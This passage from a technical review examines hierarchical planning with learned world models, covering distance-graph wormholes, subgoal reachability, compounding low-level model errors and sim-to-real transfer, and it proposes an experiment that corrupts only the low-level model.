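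The links have a direction, so in principle the graph can show that the agent can move from "no sword" to "sword" but not back, provided the distance estimates are accurate. If the value function wrongly puts two distant states close together, the search will exploit what Eysenbach and colleagues call a "wormhole", a path the agent could follow only by teleporting. The limit on link length doesn't exclude wormholes, because their estimated length is short.

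Such errors are hard to avoid because there are so many pairs. A graph of 1,000 observations has about a million links to estimate. If the value function made this mistake on only one link in 10,000, the graph would contain about 100 wormholes, and a shortest-path search is very good at finding them.

To make wormholes rarer, Eysenbach and colleagues combined the distance estimates of several value functions, using either the average or the longest. This raised success by 10% to 20% for goals at least ten steps away in simulated houses, where the agent navigates from images. The value functions were all trained on the same data, so they can still make the same mistake, as the five models on Wall may have done.

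A comparison with SPTM, an older graph planner, shows how much the quality of the distance estimates matters. SoRB reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away, while SPTM's success rate dropped quickly with distance. SoRB's distances better predicted whether the policy would reach its target, scoring 22% higher on a standard measure of this. SPTM had learned its distances from a policy that moved at random. The low-level policies don't explain the gap, because without search, SPTM's policy did better than SoRB's, and SoRB worked equally well with either policy.

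SoRB estimates distances with almost the same update as the evaluator of Zhao and colleagues, including a last bin for everything too far away. The two differ mainly in which pairs of states they train on. SoRB never has to estimate the distance to a generated state, so it has less need to train on the generator's proposals. It does have to estimate distances between states from different episodes, and training on such pairs might remove some of its wormholes.

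A planner restricted to visited states can't propose a useful state that the agent has never seen, and it needs observations from every new environment before it can plan there. In houses that were not part of training, Eysenbach and colleagues first collected 1,000 random observations. SoRB then reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away but only 40% of goals 20 steps away. Estimating all the links takes a lot of computation, so SoRB calculates the distances between stored states in advance and, when it plans, estimates only the links to the current state and the goal.

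*World Model as a Graph* (2020) describes L3P, which plans over learned landmarks spread across the space of goals. A smaller graph has fewer links that could be wormholes, since 100 landmarks give about 10,000 links instead of a million. However, each landmark matters more, and the planner can still choose a route through a single false link. The paper suggests that using L3P with a fixed set of recordings might require a measure of uncertainty for different parts of the graph.

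Hi-LeWM and Director also keep subgoals close to familiar states, Hi-LeWM by searching near recorded macro-actions and Director through its goal autoencoder. Neither method checks whether the agent can reach the subgoal from its current position. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding their evaluator to Director so that it could reject an unreachable goal and choose another, but they did not test this.

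### Local models, repeated splitting and failed plans

Goal-Space Planning, which Lo, Roice and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts the model itself by learning predictions only near a few chosen subgoals. This avoids long rollouts and predictions about places far from any subgoal. The main drawback is that the method depends on the choice of subgoals, since the planner may miss a good route that passes near none of them. A local model can also be wrong, and if it overstates how easily the agent can get from one subgoal to the next, planning can spread the inflated value to every state that leads there. Zhao and colleagues warn that infeasible subgoals could destabilise the method's value estimates in this way, and propose their evaluator as a correction.

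When a subgoal is too far away, DHP, a planner from 2025, splits the route to it at an intermediate state and keeps splitting until the low level can reach the next subgoal. The number of pieces can double each round, so five rounds could produce 32 pieces, each of which needs a check.

Splitting a route at an impossible state doesn't help, because at least one piece will end somewhere the agent can't reach, however short the others become. The method therefore depends on its reachability check. A check that is too strict makes the planner keep splitting routes the low level could already manage, while one that is too lenient makes it stop early and give the low level an impossible task. A planner that learns to propose subgoals that pass the check may also learn to propose ones that pass by mistake.

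VisualPredicator, a robot planner with a symbolic high-level model, uses failed plans to improve its abstraction. This is close to what Bacchus and Yang's problem requires. If the robot in the workshop tries the narrow door and the box gets stuck, it can add "the box fits through the door" to the preconditions, and later plans will take the longer route. Such a failure can reveal an error that every check in advance missed. Learning from it also corrects the specific mistake the planner was exploiting, as in Director.

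The robot has to fail at least once to learn this, which is acceptable for a stuck box but not for a fall down the stairs. It also has to draw the right conclusion. If it concludes that no box fits through the narrow door, it will avoid the door even with small boxes, so it will collect no evidence that the rule is wrong. An overly permissive rule is easier to correct, because the planner will use it, fail and gain another example.

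## What happens when the low-level model is wrong

The agent can fail to reach a subgoal that passed every check, because the low-level model may predict the effects of actions incorrectly. If the model overstates how far each command moves the arm, the same error occurs on the way to every subgoal. Whether hierarchy still helps depends on which parts of the planner the error affects and whether experience in the real environment corrects it. The "real" environment is the one in which the agent finally acts, which in most experiments is itself a simulator.

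### Dividing up a plan's shortfall

A plan's shortfall is the gap between the value the planner predicts and the value the agent achieves. Let Ĵ(p) be the predicted value of plan p and J(p) its actual value. Let S(p) be the value it would have if the low level reached every subgoal exactly. Then

Ĵ(p) − J(p) = [Ĵ(p) − S(p)] + [S(p) − J(p)].

The first bracket is the high-level model's error about the subgoals, and the second is the loss when the low level fails to reach them. If a subgoal is impossible, S(p) has no clear meaning, and it makes sense to count the loss as a high-level error.

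Both bracketed terms can be larger than usual when a search picked the plan for its high predicted value. Averaging each term over plans that no search selected, such as plans taken from recordings, gives the ordinary size of each error. Any shortfall in the chosen plan beyond those errors is the bias from selecting it.

| | Typical plan | Plan chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 95% |
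| Success if the low level reached every subgoal | 75% | 85% |
| Actual success | 65% | 50% |

The typical plan falls short by 15 points, 5 from the high-level model and 10 from the low level. The chosen plan falls short by 45 points, so selection accounts for 30, and 25 of those come through the low level. For example, the search might have found a narrow gap that a perfect controller could steer through but this one can't. If the high level ignores the low level's limits, the search can therefore exploit low-level errors even when the high-level model is accurate.

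Tests with oracle subgoals roughly measure how many failures come from the low level. On the Franka arm, a fifth of attempts failed even with pictures of the correct grasp as subgoals, and using predicted subgoals lowered the success rate by another 10 to 20 points. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* attributes the failures mainly to imprecise perception, such as misjudged depth, and to near misses.

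This subtraction isn't exact, because a low level may work better with one source of subgoals than another. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-level robot policy on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark with 34 tasks. The high level generates eight images leading towards the goal, and the low level outputs a short sequence of movements towards each one. Neither level uses a world model. After several rounds of training on the agent's own successes, the low level succeeded 91.2% of the time with subgoals from human demonstrations and 92.1% with subgoals from the high level. The success rate with correct subgoals is therefore not always an upper limit on what a hierarchy can achieve.

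### Five subgoals in a row

Suppose a plan has five subgoals and fails if the low level misses any of them. If the low level reaches each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the probability for each subgoal drops to 0.7, the plan succeeds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

Retrying helps a lot when failures are random. With one independent retry, the low level misses a subgoal only if it fails twice, so its chance of success rises from 0.7 to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.91⁵, or about 0.62. But if the low level fails because its model is wrong about the movement, it will plan the same movement again and fail again, so the plan's chance of success stays at 0.17.

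Real failures are probably a mixture of permanent and random ones. Suppose the low level can never reach 20% of the subgoals and reaches the others 87.5% of the time, which again gives 0.7 overall. One retry per subgoal raises this to about 0.79 and the five-subgoal plan's chance of success to about 0.30. Even unlimited retries couldn't raise the plan's chance above 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the planner would need to choose different subgoals to do better.

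Before any training on its own successes, Grislain and colleagues' agent did worse on chains of five tasks than the simple calculation predicts. It completed the first task in 83.9% of chains and all five in 29.2%. If every task had been as easy as the first and independent of the rest, it would have completed about 42% of the chains. After completing the earlier tasks, it succeeded at the next one only 74% to 79% of the time. Each new task starts wherever the last one left the objects and the arm, and these situations can be unlike those in the training data.

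Replanning raised success on single tasks from 83.3% to 89.8%, whereas one independent retry would have raised it to about 97%. Some failures were probably systematic, and a failed attempt can also use up time or leave an object somewhere awkward. Repeated attempts on the Franka arm had near-identical outcomes, which also suggests that such failures are not independent.

### Four ways the levels can share an error

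The effect of a low-level error depends on how the planner was built.

| Design | Relation between the levels' errors | What real data corrects |
|---|---|---|
| The low level learns from real experience | Linked, but the high level can learn what the low level fails to do | Both levels, in situations that the data covers |
| The low level plans with a flawed model and replans | Separate models, often with the same recordings and encoder | The starting point of the next plan, but not the model |
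| Both levels train inside one flawed model | Shared | Nothing, unless the model keeps learning |
| The high-level model is built from the low-level one | Inherited in full | The starting point of the next plan, but not the model |

### A low level that learns from real experience

If the low level keeps learning in the real environment, its failures provide training data. In SPlaTES, for example, if a skill always stops short, the planner learns to predict this and can choose another skill.

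Grislain and colleagues' method, ORCHID, corrects both levels by training them on successful attempts. It tries each task up to five times from a given starting situation and keeps the first success. After three rounds, the agent completed all five tasks in 71.3% of chains, up from 29.2% at the start.

To find out which level had improved, they trained new versions of each on the agent's successes alone, using the same amount of data as in the human demonstrations. They then combined old and new levels.

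| High level trained on | Low level trained on | Average tasks completed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 2.69 |
| The agent's successes | Demonstrations | 2.45 |
| Demonstrations | The agent's successes | 2.86 |
| The agent's successes | The agent's successes | 2.89 |

Replacing only the high level brought the subgoals closer to states that the low level reached, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues suggest this happened because a subgoal image leaves out part of the state. The same image can match both a grasp that leads to success and one that doesn't, and the old low level had learned its grasps from human subgoals.

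With subgoals from human demonstrations, the new low level succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the old one. It had adapted to its planner rather than simply become a better controller. The levels' errors therefore interact, and reducing one part of the shortfall can increase the total.

Real data also has to cover the situations in which later tasks begin. In one test, Grislain and colleagues collected new attempts only from the environment's standard starting positions. After one round, success on the first task of a chain rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, but success on all five tasks fell from 29.2% to 15.1%. When they also started attempts from the end states of earlier ones, the same kind of training raised success on the first task to 91.2% and on all five to 50.7%.

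ORCHID is also limited because it discards failures. In a simpler environment with three blocks, an agent that began with only ten demonstrations per task improved from 15.6% success to 72.6% over ten rounds. But it made no progress at stacking blocks, because its initial success rate there was close to zero and it had almost no successes to learn from. A world model can also learn from failures, since a failed movement still shows what an action does.

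### A flawed model that replans

In many planners, the low level searches with a fixed, learned model but observes the real state before each new search. How well this works depends on the kind of error in the model.

Suppose the low level has to close a distance x to a subgoal. Its model predicts that a command of size 1 moves the agent by 1, but the true movement is b. A steady push that the model doesn't know about also carries the agent away from the subgoal by d in each cycle. The low level issues a command of size x, and the remaining distance becomes

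x′ = (1 − b)x + d.

If b = 0.8 and there is no push, a fifth of the distance remains after each cycle, and the agent soon arrives despite the wrong model. With a push of d = 0.1, the distance settles at d/b = 0.125, so the agent never arrives exactly, but this may be close enough. If the agent is up against a wall that the model doesn't contain, b is 0 and replanning doesn't bring it closer. If the model has the direction wrong, with b = −0.5, each cycle multiplies the distance by 1.5.

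Replanning can correct an error in the size of a movement far more easily than an obstacle missing from the model or a reversed direction. With the latter two errors, the model makes the same false prediction from each new starting point, and the high level may keep choosing the same blocked subgoal.

Flat planners that replan get the same correction, but with hierarchy, the planner uses the low-level model over a shorter horizon. In the hardest mazes, the flat planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* searched up to 250 steps ahead, while HWM's low level searched only 10. Both replanned every four steps. On Push-T with the most distant goals, the flat planner chained up to 15 predictions and HWM's low level chained five. In a shorter search, the low-level model's errors have fewer steps to accumulate, and the planner has fewer actions with which to exploit them. However,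 the planner then relies on the high-level model for the rest of the route.

The maze experiment comes fairly close to testing planners with a wrong low-level model. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* trained the models on 25 layouts and tested the planners on 20 others, where the low-level model was probably less accurate. HWM outperformed the flat planner on the most distant goals in these unfamiliar layouts, and both planners used the same kind of low-level model. However, the high-level model was also working outside its training layouts, and the experiment didn't measure either model's errors, so it can't show how much of HWM's lead comes from tolerating low-level errors.

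The levels' errors were also not fully independent. In the mazes, HWM's high-level model used the low-level model's frozen encoder. If that encoder puts a wall slightly out of place, both levels plan with the same mistake. Sharing the encoder lets the low level aim directly at a state the high level predicts, but it also makes agreement between the two models weak evidence that either is right.

A planner can avoid repeating a failure by recording where the model was wrong. CMAX (Vemula et al., 2020) leaves an inaccurate model unchanged but steers later plans away from transitions that the robot has found the model predicts incorrectly. A hierarchical planner could treat failed subgoals the same way. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* proposes a related idea for future work, feeding information from the low-level planner back into the search for subgoals. The planner could then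 account for low-level failures before it chooses a plan.

### Two levels inside one flawed model

When both levels train inside one model, they can jointly learn a plan that is impossible in reality. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall. The low-level policy learns to reach goals on the other side by walking straight at the wall. The high-level policy learns to set such goals because, in the model, the low level always reaches them. In imagined rollouts, S(p) and J(p) are equal, so a reachability test that uses the same model will not detect the error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns more generally of policies that are optimal in imagination but infeasible or unsafe in the environment.

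Splitting the task between two policies provides no independent check here. It may even hide the error from the high-level policy, which learns only that the goal is reachable, not how the robot supposedly gets there. Director's model keeps learning, so a real collision with the wall can correct both levels. If training ends before the agent enters the real environment, neither level is corrected.

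The low-level model is wrong in *sim-to-real* transfer, where engineers train a robot's policy in a simulator and then run it on a physical robot. The simulator is the model, though people wrote it rather than training it on data. *Multi-Agent Manipulation via Locomotion using Hierarchical Sim2Real* (Nachum, Ahn and colleagues, 2019) trained both levels of a controller for four-legged robots in simulation and transferred them to physical robots without further training.

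The low level learned to walk to nearby points. Nachum and colleagues then froze it and trained a high level to choose a new point every ten steps. The three tasks were to avoid a block on the way to a target, push a block to a chosen place, and work with a second robot to move a long block into position. Each episode lasted 200 steps (20 seconds), so the high level made 20 decisions.

To prepare for errors in the simulator, they used *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulator's properties during training so that the policy can't depend on one exact version. For the low level, they varied joint friction and damping, motor strength, gravity and floor friction. They also pushed the robot's body at random and made it repeat its previous action 20% of the time. Replacing the flat floor with random bumpy terrain helped most.

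The high level needed different preparation. Once the robot could walk reliably, most of those variations no longer mattered, and the main uncertainty was where the robot would end up when told to go somewhere. Nachum and colleagues therefore added random noise to the high level's commands during training. This exposes the high level to the low level's failures, so it learns to recover when the robot ends up in the wrong place. Random noise imitates an unsteady robot better than one that always veers left, although a high level that observes the robot's position can partly correct for a constant veer too.

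The complete controllers worked on physical robots, including in the two-robot task. Nachum and colleagues report that good, efficient performance required both hierarchy and randomization. Their explanation of why hierarchy helps with a faulty simulator is plausible. A flat policy has to handle every variation at once, including in the joints, the terrain and the objects, and too much variation can make a policy so cautious that it fails at the task. Training the levels separately exposes each one only to the uncertainties relevant to it. But these policies learned by trial and error and did not plan with a model, so their success doesn't show how a planner would handle the same errors.

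Mankowitz and colleagues proposed a more formal approach in *Learning Robust Options* (2018). Their agent learns skills that should perform acceptably across a whole set of possible dynamics, instead of performing best under a single estimate. With neural networks, skills trained this way worked over a much wider range of dynamics than skills trained the ordinary way. Errors outside the chosen set can still make the skills fail.

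### Building the high-level model from the low-level one

The high level depends most on the low-level model when it runs that model to make its predictions. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (Wang, Darrell and colleagues, 2026) builds such a planner around PEVA, a world model that predicts what a person wearing a camera will see after moving. Each PEVA action has 48 numbers, which describe changes in the position of the pelvis and the angles of 15 upper-body joints, so a two-second plan of eight actions has 384.

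Wang and colleagues left PEVA unchanged and trained a policy to produce realistic movements. The policy's input is four points on the current picture (eight numbers), which mark where the pelvis, head and hands should go. The policy turns these points into eight joint actions, and PEVA predicts the resulting pictures one after another. Together, the policy and PEVA form a "lifted" model that predicts the view two seconds ahead from the four points.

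This design makes the search space much smaller but doesn't reduce compounding error, because PEVA still makes eight predictions in a row. Any systematic error in PEVA also becomes an error in the high-level model. The two planners differ only in which movements they can give PEVA as input.

The experiment is therefore a useful test of search restrictions. In each of 128 tasks, CEM searched for a plan whose final predicted image resembled a goal image. Wang and colleagues then measured how far the joints would end up from their true goal positions.

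| Method | Average distance from the goal pose |
|---|---|
| No movement | 0.704 m |
| CEM over joint actions | 0.616 m |
| Hierarchical Diffusion Policy, without search | 0.512 m |
| CEM over marked points | 0.374 m |

Wang and colleagues describe the lifted planner's error as 3.8 times lower, but that figure is the ratio of the two improvements, 0.330 metres and 0.088 metres. The remaining error is about 39% lower. A conference version by Wang, Darrell and colleagues, *Lifting Ego World Models for Planning and Control*, reports an improvement of up to 4.7 times.

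The flat search scored better than the lifted planner on its own measure, the similarity of its final predicted pictures to the goal, but its poses were worse. Its pose error also rose after the first round of CEM, and some of its plans twisted a shoulder or the torso into an unnatural position. Wang and colleagues suggest that the flat search may be "hacking" the similarity score and that the policy prevents this by allowing only plausible human movements.

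Model exploitation is one possible explanation. PEVA may wrongly predict that contorted movements would produce a good view. Alternatively, the movements might really produce a good view despite the wrong pose, because a head-mounted camera rarely shows much of the wearer's body. The fault would then lie in the score, as in reward hacking. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody carried out the movements. Wang and colleagues calculated each final pose by adding up the planned joint changes, which ignores balance and collisions, so a plan that put a hand through a table could still get a good result.

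A second experiment used DexWM, a world model for detailed hand movements. Flat CEM did worse than not moving, increasing the average error from 10.46 cm to 13.81 cm, while the lifted planner reduced it to 7.98 cm. Wang and colleagues also measured DexWM's compounding error on recorded movements. Predicting two seconds ahead in one step gave an error of 0.818, compared with 0.868 in four steps and 0.994 in eight. The lifted design did not remove this compounding error, so they had DexWM predict the whole two seconds in one step when planning.

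Wang and colleagues also trained the low-level policy without videos from three locations and then tested it there. The lifted planner's average error rose only from 0.333 to 0.362 metres, still well below the flat planner's 0.553. The policy's short-range movements evidently carried over to new places. But PEVA, the low-level model, had trained on those locations, so the test weakened only the policy.

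### The missing comparison

A direct test would corrupt only the low-level model and compare flat and hierarchical planners that both use it. None of the experiments described here does this, though such a study may exist.

None of the closest studies gave flat and hierarchical planners the same deliberately damaged low-level model and then executed their plans. HWM and Hi-LeWM use the same low-level design as the flat planners they were compared with, but *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* and Caselli and colleagues never deliberately damaged the low-level model. A hierarchical planner can do better in such a comparison by avoiding greedy shortcuts, even if it tolerates low-level errors no better than a flat planner. Wang and colleagues gave both planners the same model but did not execute the plans, so the levels could not correct any errors. Grislain and colleagues' agent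 has no low-level model.

A physical disturbance doesn't substitute for a wrong low-level model either. When Gürtler and Martius pushed their robot, the force lasted one step, and the low level could then recover using what it had already learned about walking. A wrong model causes errors at every step, including during recovery. The test also had no flat planner for comparison.

An experimenter could start with the faulty Wall data that Tian and colleagues discovered, training the low-level model on the mislabelled positions and the high-level model on the corrected ones, then giving a flat planner the same faulty low-level model. The low-level planner would search over shorter distances than the flat planner, which might leave it less room to exploit the model's errors, but it might instead choose overly large actions on the way to every subgoal. Repeating the test with random label errors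 of the same average size would show how much of the damage comes from errors that replanning can't average out. A third version, with a high-level model built from the faulty low-level one, would show how much of the benefit of hierarchy depends on having a second, more accurate model.
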